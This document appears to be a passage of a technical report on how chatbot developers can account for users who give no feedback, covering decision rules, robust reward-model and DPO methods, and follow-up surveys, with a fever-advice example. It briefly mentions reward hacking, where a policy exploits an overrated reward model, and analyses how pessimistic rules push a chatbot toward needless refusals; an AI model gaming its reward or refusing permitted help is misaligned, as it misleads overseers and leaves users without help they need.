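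Under minimax regret, the company now chooses *c*, or gives *a* to about 10 per cent of users if it can split them. A Bayesian who considers only the two extreme states needs to be about 90 per cent sure that *a* is better before starting with it. Irreversible harm justifies caution under every criterion, not only maximin, provided that the company counts the whole loss.

A safe default can also justify a pessimistic policy, but only if the company knows that the default is safe. The argument for *c* assumed that it was worth 0.5 to everyone. If the company had learned this figure only from the 10 per cent who respond, the worst case for *c* would be 0.05, and maximin would select *a* again. A helpline number is of little use to someone who can't get through, and a referral may be of little use to someone far from a hospital. These users may well be less likely than others to rate the answer.

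A small change in the guaranteed minimum can also change the choice under maximin. If silent users could average anything from 0.04 to 1 for *c*, and anything from 0 to 1 for *a*, the worst case for *c* would be 0.086, and a company using maximin would pick it over *a*. That 0.04 difference in the minimum would outweigh everything the company had learned from respondents.

Silent users also haven't agreed to the risk, unlike people who gamble with their own health. They can't object either, so the company may never hear about its mistakes, and the harm is likely to last longer. This strengthens the argument from irreversibility, but it applies to excessive caution too. A patient who spent the night waiting for a helpline when they could have managed a fever at home is just as silent as one who stayed at home too long.

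Maximin here maximises the population's average welfare in the worst state, so it may not protect the worst-off users, even though some people favour it for that purpose. An answer that guarantees an average of 0.5 could still give half of the users nothing.

### What caution costs

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore evidence, however much they collect. In the fever example, maximin ranks *c* above *a* until 0.8p exceeds 0.5, which requires a response rate above 62.5 per cent. At a response rate of 10 per cent, even a billion ratings would not change that ranking.

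The problem is even worse when the rule is chosen before the data come in. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, never adopting the new policy, regardless of the data, is a maximin rule. In the worst state the new policy is harmful, and a rule that sometimes adopts it risks adopting it in that state. If both policies could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin, so the criterion gives no guidance.

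The best reply is that the range of states is often too wide. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents score *a* at 1 and the rest score it at 0. If the company can defend a limit on selection, then for any Γ below 2.5 the worst case for *a* stays above 0.5 and maximin picks *a* over *c*. This covers much of the range from 1.25 to 3.5 based on Morandi and Viswanathan's figures. An extreme worst case deserves attention only if someone can describe how it might happen. Opocher mentions a similar objection to minimax regret, that it sometimes depends on implausible states, and suggests reconsidering which states are still possible once the data are in.

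Protecting a default can also do harm. Manski gives the example of a cancer that patients survive for one year on average with the existing treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. A conventional trial favours the existing treatment because it came first, allowing a 5 per cent chance of adopting the new one if it is worse and a 20 per cent chance of rejecting it if it is better. The expected loss is about 12 days of life in the first case and almost ten months in the second. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger loss to about two and a half months.

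Chatbot defaults may have even less justification. If a company used max-min gain for every change, it might keep answer *b* for years because someone wrote it first. As Lei and colleagues note, the criterion offers safe improvements when the existing policy is already reasonably good, but relying on this requires evidence that the default is good. One test is whether the company would switch to *b* today if *a* were already in use.

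Pessimism is especially likely to produce needless refusals. A refusal does little, so its effects seem easy to bound, while a detailed answer could help or harm in many ways. A maximin policy will then tend to refuse even when answering in detail would be better for most people. The company can reduce this tendency by judging refusals by what happens to users afterwards. If some patients who get only a helpline number go without help, the refusal has a bad worst case too.

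### When adding an option changes the choice

Under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can reverse the choice between two others, a problem the other criteria avoid. Between *a* and *c*, minimax regret favors *a*. Suppose the company now puts *b* back on the list. Silent users might hate *a* and love *b*, in which case *a* would fall short of the best option by 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88. The largest regret is 0.92 for *b* and still 0.48 for *c*, so the criterion now favors *c*, although the company has learned nothing new about *a* or *c*.

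If the company can split its users, 47 per cent get *c* when only *a* and *c* are available. Adding *b* changes the split to 51 per cent for *a* and 49 per cent for *b*, and nobody gets *c*. Mixing *a* with *b* protects against the states in which one is excellent and the other terrible, so *c* is no longer needed.

This matters because a company decides which answers to list, and could steer the choice by adding one that nobody intends to use. Adding an answer never reverses the order of *a* and *c* under maximin or Bayesian choice, or under max-min gain as long as the default stays the same.

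Defenders of minimax regret can reply that regret measures a missed opportunity, so it should depend on which opportunities exist. Manski values the criterion because a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state, so adding an option can show that an old choice was further from the best than it seemed. This explains the reversal but doesn't make it harmless, since a company that can't safely offer *b* loses nothing by not offering it. The company should leave such options off the list it compares.

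A more convincing reply is to question the state that caused the reversal, in which silent users average 0 for *a* and 1 for *b* even though both are sensible answers to the same question. If their averages for the two answers can't differ by more than about 0.55, minimax regret still picks *a* from all three after *b* is added. A company that uses the criterion should check whether small changes to the list change its choice, and question the assumed states if they do.

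### Choosing a criterion

Bayesian choice is most defensible when the company has evidence for its probabilities, such as earlier studies that recruited people who normally stay silent. Without such evidence, the prior determines the result. At a 10 per cent response rate, raising the expected average for silent users from 0.4 to 0.5 changes the choice from *c* to *a*. Manski thinks people often can't state a credible prior, and notes that statisticians don't agree on a default one.

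Imitating a cautious rule with a cautious prior doesn't always work either. Suppose the company gives a 47 per cent chance that silent users average 1 for *a*, and otherwise expects them to average 0. Under this prior, which makes the choice between *a* and *c* hardest, the two answers have equal expected welfare. A Bayesian may therefore give *a* to everyone, with a maximum regret of 0.42 instead of 0.22. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn that, in general, the best response to a nearly worst-case prior can be far from the minimax solution.

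Minimax regret suits a company that can't defend a prior and cares about mistakes in both directions, as it should with ordinary health advice. The company has to settle the list of answers on other grounds and be able to defend the extreme states. If it isn't willing to split users between answers, it can give everyone the answer with the smaller maximum regret.

Max-min gain is reasonable when the default has a good record with the whole population and changing it would be disruptive or hard to reverse. Maximin is justified only if there is a worst case the company must avoid, even if that means much worse results in other cases, and the company knows of an alternative that does better in that worst case. An answer about fever that might keep someone with sepsis at home could meet the first condition. If the alternative is to tell patients to ring a helpline, the second condition depends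 on whether they get through.

A company with partial evidence can combine the approaches. Manski describes hybrid criteria for people who can state some probabilities but not others. Suppose the company is confident only that the expected average for silent users is between 0.4 and 0.7 for *a*. Expected welfare from *a* is then between 0.44 and 0.71. Under maximin, the company would still choose *c*, but this could now sacrifice up to 0.21 in expected welfare, while choosing *a* could lose at most 0.06, so the company would need a very good reason to keep refusing to answer.

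## Do robust training methods protect users who gave no feedback?

Developers can already choose from many training methods called "pessimistic" or "robust". Each optimizes for the worst case within some set of possibilities, so it protects silent users only if that set includes their preferences. Most published methods were designed for other problems, such as responses that few people had rated, mislabelled comparisons and unfamiliar prompts, so their sets leave those preferences out.

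### Pessimism about untested responses

Suppose 1,600 people have scored answer *a* to the fever question, with an average of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The records also contain twenty other answers, each with only four ratings and a true average of 0.50. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of four scores has a standard error of 0.2, and the highest of the twenty averages will be about 0.87. A developer who picks the answer with the highest average will nearly always pick one of these twenty worse answers instead of *a*.

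Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse this problem for offline reinforcement learning in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They subtract from each estimate a margin large enough to cover its likely error, and choose the option with the highest resulting *lower confidence bound*. With a margin of two standard errors, the bound is 0.68 for *a* and about 0.47 for the luckiest of the others, so the developer picks *a*.

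If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, a developer who chooses the answer with the highest lower bound loses at most twice the best answer's margin, however little anyone knows about the other answers. The chosen answer is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best answer's lower bound. The best answer's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value. Jin and colleagues prove the same for tasks with many steps, where the margins add up along the path that the best policy would take.

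The records therefore need to cover only what the best policy would do, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. *All-policy coverage* is much more demanding because it requires good data on everything any policy might do. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain coverage using the ratio between how often a new policy would take an action and how often the old policy took it. The ratio must be finite, so the old policy must sometimes have taken any action the new one would take.

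Coverage depends on which responses were rated, while the overlap condition for reweighting depends on who rated them. A company could have excellent coverage, with thousands of ratings for every plausible answer about a fever, without any from people over 70.

The margin also shrinks as ratings accumulate, because it measures sampling error. With a million ratings of *a*, two standard errors come to 0.0008, and the pessimistic developer acts almost exactly like one who follows the raters' averages. If those raters are only 2 per cent of users, the average for all users could still take almost any value.

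Jin and colleagues make one assumption about how the data arose, which is that they come from the environment in which the policy will operate. They call this *compliance* and describe it as minimal. It is easy to accept for a game or a simulator, but Jiang and Xie point out that in applications such as clinical trials and online education, the patients or students are part of the environment. If silent users react to answers differently from raters, the ratings come from a different environment and the guarantee doesn't apply. A developer could subtract a second margin for silent users, but more ratings wouldn't shrink it, and the developer couldn't determine its size from the ratings.

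### Pessimistic reward models

In RLHF, the policy may find responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. The usual defence is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose making the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

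1. For each prompt, draw several responses from a base model (64 in the main experiments) and keep the one with the highest reward.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference model's response, while still predicting the raters' comparisons well.

Developers then train the policy against the adjusted rewards without a penalty. Xu and colleagues tested this on a standard summarisation dataset, using a model with a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the resulting summaries were better than human ones:

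| Reward model | Win rate with the penalty | Win rate without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, and PET prevented this. PET also raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent when the researchers took the best of 64 responses without further training. But the extra pessimism isn't always needed, since the ordinary reward model with the usual penalty did nearly as well as PET without one. Combining PET with the penalty lowered the win rate. PET had a clearer advantage in a second test, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8 for the standard method.

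Xu and colleagues prove that PET's policy does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the dataset covers, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. They measure performance by the reward function behind the dataset's labels, that is, by the raters' preferences.

The fever question shows what this means for everyone else. Suppose the base and reference models both give answers *a* and *b* equally often. The best of 64 draws is then practically always the answer with the higher reward, and its advantage over the reference is half the reward gap, g/2. If 70 per cent of raters prefer *a*, and B is the weight on predicting their choices, PET minimises

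g/2 − B × [0.7 log σ(g) + 0.3 log σ(−g)]

for positive g. The minimum is where σ(g) = 0.7 − 1/(2B). With B = 10, the adjusted reward implies that 65 per cent prefer *a*, and with B at or below 2.5 the gap disappears. It never becomes negative, because giving *b* the higher reward would fit the labels worse and create a new advantage to remove. PET can weaken the raters' majority but can't reverse it, even if every silent user prefers *b*.

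### Preparing for different data

Distributionally robust optimisation comes closer to the problem of silent users, because it allows the people or prompts in deployment to differ from those in the data. Let P₀ be the distribution of the recorded comparisons, f the model, and D a measure of distance between distributions. Developers choose f to solve

min over f, max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the average loss of f under P

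For a reward model r, the loss on a comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), as in ordinary training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it replaces r with τ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving the response and the original model's. The radius ρ sets how far the deployment data may differ from the training data, and ρ = 0 gives ordinary training.

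Four distances are common:

| Distance | Definition | Distributions within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences between P and P₀ | Up to a fraction ρ of the probability can move to any other comparisons |
| Chi-squared | Average of (P/P₀ − 1)² under P₀ | Recorded comparisons with new weights, where large changes in weight use up the most distance |
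| Kullback–Leibler | Average of log(P/P₀) under P | Recorded comparisons with new weights, which in the worst case grow exponentially with the loss |
| Wasserstein | Least cost of moving probability to turn P₀ into P | Can include comparisons nobody made, if they are similar enough to recorded ones |

The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler versions can't give weight to anything missing from the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) illustrates the need for robustness with a picture in which the users' preferences lie in a region completely separate from the training population's. No finite radius would include those users under either distance.

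A Wasserstein radius could include users who gave no feedback. Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*. But it depends on the distance between individual comparisons, and someone has to choose how to measure that. For the fever question, they would have to decide how far a preference for staying at home is from a preference for seeing a doctor, and how far a healthy adult's question is from the same question asked by someone with a heart condition.

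Even without new kinds of comparison, reweighting can represent a population in which most people prefer *b*, as long as some raters did. The necessary radius varies with the distance. These figures are for the fever question, with 70 per cent of raters preferring *a*:

| Distance | ρ at which an even split becomes possible | ρ that includes every possible share at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
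| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.087 | 1.1 |

So a radius of 0.1 preserves the majority for *a* under total variation but not under Kullback–Leibler. Users learn very little if a developer reports only that training was "robust with ρ = 0.1" and doesn't say which divergence was used.

### Who chooses the radius?

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation. In each batch of comparisons, their algorithm finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weighting that make the loss largest, then updates the model using those weights. They trained reward models with two billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model has to pick the better of two responses:

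| Radius ρ | Average score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 |

The gain at a radius of 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors, although reasoning scores rose from 66.8 to 71.4. At larger radii, performance fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A developer who makes no assumptions about silent users would need one of those larger radii. The distribution for all users is a mixture of a fraction p of raters and 1 − p of silent users, so its total variation distance from the raters' distribution is at most 1 − p. If 2 per cent of users respond, a radius of 0.98 is certain to include the distribution for all users. A reward model trained for that radius would be almost useless, for the same reason that the bounds without assumptions are.

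A smaller radius needs a justification from outside the training data. One option is to use Γ, the limit on selection used earlier, which implies a total variation distance of at most (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1), or 0.2 for Γ = 1.5. Mandal and colleagues' experiments did not identify a radius that works in general. The best value was 0.2 for reward models, while for robust DPO it was 0.4 on one unfamiliar test and 0.8 on another. A developer could tune ρ on data from the intended users, but a developer who had preference data from silent users could train on it directly.

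Some of the gains may have little to do with protection against unfamiliar data. Robust DPO with the largest radius raised accuracy from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent on held-out data similar to its training data. Protecting against a different population should normally lower accuracy when the population hasn't changed. The extra weight on difficult comparisons may simply have helped the model learn.

The second stage of the method also guards against a narrower risk than the first. When Mandal and colleagues train the policy, they let the distribution of prompts vary but keep the learned reward model fixed. This protects users who ask unusual questions if they want the same answers as the raters, but it doesn't help users who ask common questions and prefer different answers.

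### Tests with changed preferences

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested what happens when preferences themselves change. In one experiment they trained a small language model on simulated preferences for text that expressed mostly fear and a little anger, then evaluated it with preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best close to the training mixture and worsened as the mixture changed. The robust versions of DPO, based on Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler distances, stayed fairly stable.

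This resembles a difference between raters and silent users, but the researchers built both sets of preferences from the same two emotions, and both emotions influenced the training labels. Silent users may care about something that hardly affected the raters' choices, such as how far away the nearest hospital is. In a second experiment, which again used reward models in place of people, the robust versions also did better than DPO on qualities that the training labels hadn't directly rewarded.

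In the largest test, which used a model with eight billion parameters, the Kullback–Leibler version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. The improvement in following instructions doesn't show that the model serves an overlooked group any better.

The theory behind these methods doesn't show whether the radius is large enough either. Xu and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the error in the trained model's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). Sahu and Wells improve this to n^(−1/2), the usual rate for ordinary training. Both results measure error relative to the best model *for a given radius*, so more comparisons bring the trained model closer to that one even if the radius is too small to include silent users.

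The practical Wasserstein algorithm fits the problem of silent users even less well. To avoid searching over distributions, it adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when a comparison changes slightly. The theorem that justifies this shortcut assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which suits sampling error but not the difference between raters and silent users.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that letting prompts and responses vary makes training too cautious, since the worst case may involve prompts that nobody would send. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the choice share for each comparison. If a share q of annotators prefer *a*, the method considers shares between

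q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q))

For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the interval is about 0.56 to 0.84. The worst case is always at one end of the interval, so calculating it takes almost no extra time.

This method targets the right quantity, and Kim and colleagues are right that collecting more labels is unlikely to remove uncertainty about preferences. But the interval has no width when annotators are unanimous. If all ten annotators choose *a*, the method assumes everyone else would too. When each comparison has only one label, as is common with human annotators, q is always 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, unless the developers soften the labels by hand.

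DPO-PRO was tested on labels flipped at random. Flipping a fifth of the labels turns a 70 per cent majority into 62 per cent, and flipping fewer than half never reverses a majority. Selection in who gives feedback can reverse a majority or make it look smaller than it is.

### Robust predictions and welfare

Even with a correct radius, these methods would not protect average welfare, because the loss measures how well the model predicts choices. For a single question with freely adjustable scores, if the share of users who prefer *a* could be anything from 55 to 85 per cent, the robust reward model predicts 55 per cent, because that minimises its worst-case loss. If the share could be anything from 40 to 85 per cent, it predicts 50 per cent. That prediction has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the true share is, and any other prediction has a larger loss if users are evenly split.

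In general, the robust prediction is the possible share closest to one half. A reward of this kind can rate *a* and *b* equally, but it can't favour *b* while a majority for *a* remains possible. When the two are rated equally, the penalty keeps the policy unchanged, so the model answers as it did before preference training. This is similar to max-min gain with the original model as the default.

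A prediction of 55 per cent for *a* also does not establish that *a* is better on average. As we saw earlier, if utility gaps can reach 4, a choice share of 55 per cent is compatible with an average loss of 0.34. The robust method would still recommend *a*, because its worst case accounts for how many people disagree but not for how much they could lose.

The worst-case weights also go to comparisons that the model predicts poorly, which aren't necessarily the ones where people are badly served. A careless rater's random choices are hard to predict, and so are choices between two equally good poems. A harmful answer that every rater likes gets little weight because their preference for it is easy to predict.

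### Protecting the worst-off group

Other methods account for groups with different preferences. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) infers several reward functions by alternating between estimating which group each comparison comes from and refitting each group's reward function. It then trains the policy to maximise the worst-off group's reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) starts with a separate dataset for each known group and minimises the DPO loss under the worst possible weighting of the groups.

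These methods can protect silent users when each one belongs to an observed group and has the same utilities as that group's other members. In that case, the average for silent users can't be lower than the average for the worst-off group. The developer doesn't need to know how many silent users are in each group, so these methods are more useful than reweighting when it lacks data on its users.

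The guarantee fails if silent users include a group that the data don't represent. Suppose the company has to give everyone the same fever answer, and the groups have these utilities:

| Group | Gave feedback? | Answer *a*: manage at home | Answer *b*: see a doctor today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Novices | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| People who can't reach a doctor | No | 0.7 | 0.2 |

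Among the observed groups, the lowest utility is 0.5 with *a* and 0.6 with *b*, so a max-min rule picks *b*. This choice harms the people who can't reach a doctor, a group the company doesn't know about. They get 0.2 with *b* but would have got 0.7 with *a*, which would have given everyone at least 0.5.

Using losses instead of utilities adds another difficulty. If one group is evenly split between two answers and 90 per cent of another group prefer *a*, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. A method that minimises the larger loss, and has to make one prediction for both groups, will predict that 50 per cent prefer *a*, even though the second group clearly prefers it.

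The robust DPO methods of 2025 moved away from groups. Xu and colleagues note that their version needs no group labels because it works with a single dataset that mixes everyone's preferences, and Sahu and Wells continue this approach. These methods are easier to apply, but developers can no longer check which people the worst case represents. If the groups were named, someone might at least notice that one was missing.

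### Considering every reward that fits the feedback

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take an approach much closer to partial identification. They start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. They choose the output whose largest possible error over this set is smallest, and they report that error. Most reward learning instead picks one member of the set and treats it as the true reward function.

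Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another for a person whose rewards are unknown. The feedback can include demonstrations of near-optimal behaviour and comparisons between single attempts at a task or between whole policies. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions. For example, if the person prefers one attempt to another, the preferred attempt's total reward must be at least as high.

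The algorithm then finds the smallest difference (m) and the largest difference (M) between the two policies that the remaining reward functions allow. To find m, it repeatedly changes the reward function a little to reduce the difference, and raises a penalty on any piece of feedback that the new function contradicts. It finds M the same way, but increases the difference. The best estimate of the difference is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its largest possible error is (M − m)/2.

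In a small demonstration, Rob-ReL estimates how much a simulated person called Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left, on a road with three objects whose values to her are unknown. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by up to 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. An arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers, and a developer who saw only one fitted reward function wouldn't know that.

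Rob-ReL assumes that all feedback comes from the same reward function, so it would need two changes to cover silent users. First, each rater needs a reward function of their own. If one rater prefers *a* and another prefers *b*, a single function can satisfy both only by making the answers exactly equal. Rob-ReL would then report a difference of zero and no uncertainty. (The formal guarantee wouldn't apply, because it requires a reward function that satisfies every comparison with some room to spare.)

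With separate functions on a scale from 0 to 1, the seven in ten raters who prefer *a* each gain between 0 and 1 from it, and the other three each lose between 0 and 1. The raters' average gain is therefore between −0.3 and 0.7.

The second change is to add a reward function for the silent users' average and weight it by their share of the population. The data contain no feedback to constrain this function, so at a response rate of 2 per cent, the average gain for all users could be anything from −0.986 to 0.994. Developers could narrow this range by adding the earlier constraint that the two groups' averages differ by at most K. With K = 0.1, the range is about −0.40 to 0.80.

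This constraint has the same mathematical form as a comparison between policies, so the algorithm could handle it with little change. But the developers would have to learn a realistic value of K from people who don't normally give feedback.

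## What new data would narrow the bounds?

The existing ratings contain no information about q₀, the share of silent users who prefer answer *a*. To narrow the bounds, a company has to observe something about those users or assume something about them. Most proposals do some of each:

| Source of data | What it reveals | What the company must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of a random sample of silent users | The preferences of those who reply | Asking people doesn't change their preferences |
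| Randomised invitations or payments | The preferences of people who respond only when invited or paid, and whether ratings are biased | The offer changes who responds, but not what they prefer |
| Behaviour during a chat | Signs of satisfaction or preference in people who never rate | The signs mean the same for silent users as for raters, and reflect welfare |
| A few comparisons from each new user | That user's own preferences | The model has learned about the things this user cares about |
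| Simulated users | A language model's guess about people with certain traits | Silent users would answer as the model guesses |

### Following up a random sample

The most direct method is to pick silent users at random and ask them to compare the two answers. Suppose a fraction f of the sample replies, and a share q_f of those people prefer *a*. Let q_r be the share among people who still refuse. Because the sample is random, these figures also describe silent users in general, apart from sampling error, so

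θ = pq + (1 − p)[f·q_f + (1 − f)·q_r]

Only q_r is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1. The bounds therefore have width (1 − p)(1 − f), which is the old width times the share of the sample that still refuses.

For the fever question, p is 0.02 and the old width was 0.98. If 60 per cent of the sample replies, the new width is 0.98 × 0.4, or about 0.39. If 40 per cent of those who reply prefer *a*, the share among all users is between 25 and 64 per cent. A majority could still prefer *a*, but only if at least 64 per cent of the people who refused twice prefer it.

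The follow-up sample can be small. If 600 of 1,000 people reply, the standard error of each end of the interval is at most about 1.5 percentage points. Those 600 replies narrow the bounds far more than another million volunteered ratings would.

Any further assumption now has to cover only the people who refused again, about 39 per cent of users instead of 98 per cent. If the share of them who prefer *a* is within 20 points of the share among those who replied to the follow-up, between 33 and 48 per cent of all users prefer *a*, so most prefer *b*. If the company tries the refusers again and half of them reply, the width of the bounds falls to about 0.20.

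*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to randomised experiments. In the paper's replication of an earlier survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 participants reported no outcome. The outcome was measured from 0 to 6, and the worst-case bounds on the treatment effect were 3.25 points wide. Following up 100 of the 536 reduced the width to 0.91. The formula above implies that roughly 28 per cent of those 100 still gave no answer.

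As with the original ratings, adjusting for recorded traits doesn't narrow these bounds. It only makes the estimated bounds more precise, according to the documentation for *attrition*, a software package that calculates them.

The company can also use a follow-up to ask what happened after the chat, such as whether the person saw a doctor and how the illness went. The answers are better evidence about welfare than a preference is. The company still has to assume that people remember accurately, and that someone who compares two fever answers after recovering would have chosen the same one while ill. The people who fared worst may also be the least likely to reply, so the people who account for the remaining 39 points of width could include those most seriously harmed.

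### Randomised invitations and payments

A company can also vary at random how strongly it encourages people to give feedback. Economists call such a variation an *instrument* if it changes who responds but not what people prefer. Random assignment makes θ the same in every group, apart from chance, so θ must lie within the bounds from each of them. If group z has response rate p_z and choice share q_z, then

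largest p_z·q_z ≤ θ ≤ smallest [p_z·q_z + 1 − p_z]

Suppose that without an invitation 2 per cent of users respond and 70 per cent of them prefer *a*, while with an invitation 30 per cent respond and half of them prefer *a*. The bounds are 0.014 to 0.994 without the invitation and 0.15 to 0.85 with it. The second interval lies inside the first, so it is also their intersection. This is always the case if everyone who would respond without an invitation would also respond with one, because the invitation can only add to the people known to prefer *a* and the people known to prefer *b*.

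Intersecting the bounds helps more when different offers attract different people. Suppose 40 per cent respond to a payment, and 80 per cent of them prefer *a*. Suppose 40 per cent also respond to a more visible button, but 30 per cent of them prefer *a*. The bounds on the share who prefer *a* are 0.32 to 0.92 from the payment and 0.12 to 0.72 from the button. Together they give 0.32 to 0.72, a third narrower than either.

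Randomisation also provides a test for bias. If feedback were unrelated to preference, the choice share would be the same in every group. In the invitation example, it falls from 70 to 50 per cent. The company can also calculate the choice share among people who respond only when invited, which is (0.15 − 0.014)/(0.30 − 0.02), or about 49 per cent.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tried this in a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults and varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 from zero to 10 per cent. The response rate was 46 per cent without the incentive and 52 per cent with the highest incentives. The agency could also link everyone in the sample to official records of employment and earnings, so the researchers knew the correct answers for people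 who hadn't responded.

Without assumptions, the survey put employment before the lockdown between 30 and 83 per cent. Using the random incentives narrowed this only to between 34 and 83 per cent. The true figure was 57 per cent.

The test for bias worked much better. Among participants offered the highest incentives, 10.4 per cent had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5 per cent of those offered nothing. The people who took part only because of the incentive did not differ detectably from other participants in age, gender, schooling or immigrant status, so a company that recorded only such traits would have missed the difference in benefit applications. Reweighting by these traits sometimes made the bias worse. In the group offered the highest incentives, it raised the error in the estimated share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

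Getting more people to respond also increased some of the bias. Before the lockdown, participants offered no incentive had earned 18 per cent more than the population average, and those offered the highest incentives had earned 30 per cent more. Dutz and colleagues found that incentives and reminders attracted different people. Those who responded early only because of the incentive had earned about $6,800 a month, though this estimate is imprecise. Those who responded only after a late reminder had earned about $3,200, compared with $3,700 for people who responded early without an incentive.

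Average earnings were $3,096, but a researcher who saw only the effect of incentives might assume that the more reluctant people are to respond, the more they earn, which put the average between $5,813 and $8,463. That assumption failed because many people had probably never seen the invitation, and they differed from those who saw it and declined. Dutz and colleagues therefore built a model with both kinds of non-participant. One version produced bounds that contained the truth for five of six outcomes, but it needed several extra assumptions, including that 40 per cent of the sample never saw an invitation. A more restrictive version still put earnings before the lockdown above $4,100.

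Chatbot users seem to have a similar mixture of reasons for not giving feedback. In the survey of ChatGPT users described earlier, some who had given none hadn't known they could, and others lacked the time or interest. A more visible button might reach the first group and a payment might reach the second, so a company would learn more by randomising both than by raising the payment alone.

The incentive must not change the answers people give. In the Norwegian survey, 98 per cent of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records, and accuracy hardly varied with the incentive. Preferences have no official records to check against, and someone paid to compare answers about fever may choose without reading them.

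### Behaviour in place of ratings

People who never rate an answer still write messages, scroll and copy text. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that Google's programmers sent after an answer. The model labelled about 8 per cent of turns positive or negative, compared with 0.6 per cent that received a thumbs rating. Its labels matched human judgments in 75 per cent of a test sample.

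Even if every label were correct, 8 per cent coverage would leave bounds 92 points wide, unless the company also assumed something about neutral messages. About a third of conversations had only one message from the user, so there was no later message to classify. Someone who asks about a fever, reads the answer and leaves would be in this group. Users who were most negative in the first weeks were also somewhat less likely to return, though the correlation was only 0.15.

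Mouse movements could provide data on more people. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse positions of 59 paid workers and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 side-by-side comparisons of two answers, a model that used only the text predicted the worker's choice 55 per cent of the time. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. The mouse data were more informative than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and read further into them.

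To see what 64 per cent accuracy could establish, suppose the company shows both fever answers to silent users and classifies 45 per cent of them as preferring *a*. If the classifier has the same accuracy s for people who prefer *a* and people who prefer *b*, then

q₀ = (0.45 − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1)

At s = 0.64, this gives 32 per cent. If accuracy among silent users is only 58 per cent, it gives 19 per cent. The company needs to know s to determine the size of the majority, but any accuracy above one half implies that most silent users prefer *b*.

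Even that conclusion depends on the classifier being equally accurate for both groups. Answer *a* is shorter, so people who like it may finish it quickly and look as if they prefer *b*. If the classifier is right about 54 per cent of people who prefer *a* and 74 per cent of those who prefer *b*, the same reading of 45 per cent implies that 68 per cent prefer *a*. To measure these error rates among silent users, the company would have to ask a sample of them which answer they prefer, so behavioural data work best as an addition to a follow-up.

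The share of people who copy an answer doesn't show how many like it. *ImplicitRM*, the method proposed in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treats the chance that someone copies an answer as the chance that they like it multiplied by the chance that they would act on liking it. If 12 per cent of people copy an answer, it could be that 12 per cent like it and all of them copy it, or that 80 per cent like it and 15 per cent of those copy it. The method estimates both chances from the text of the prompt and answer. Its guarantee of unbiasedness holds only if both estimates are correct, and copying data alone can't confirm that they are. The paper's experiments used simulated copying, based on datasets in which the true ratings were known.

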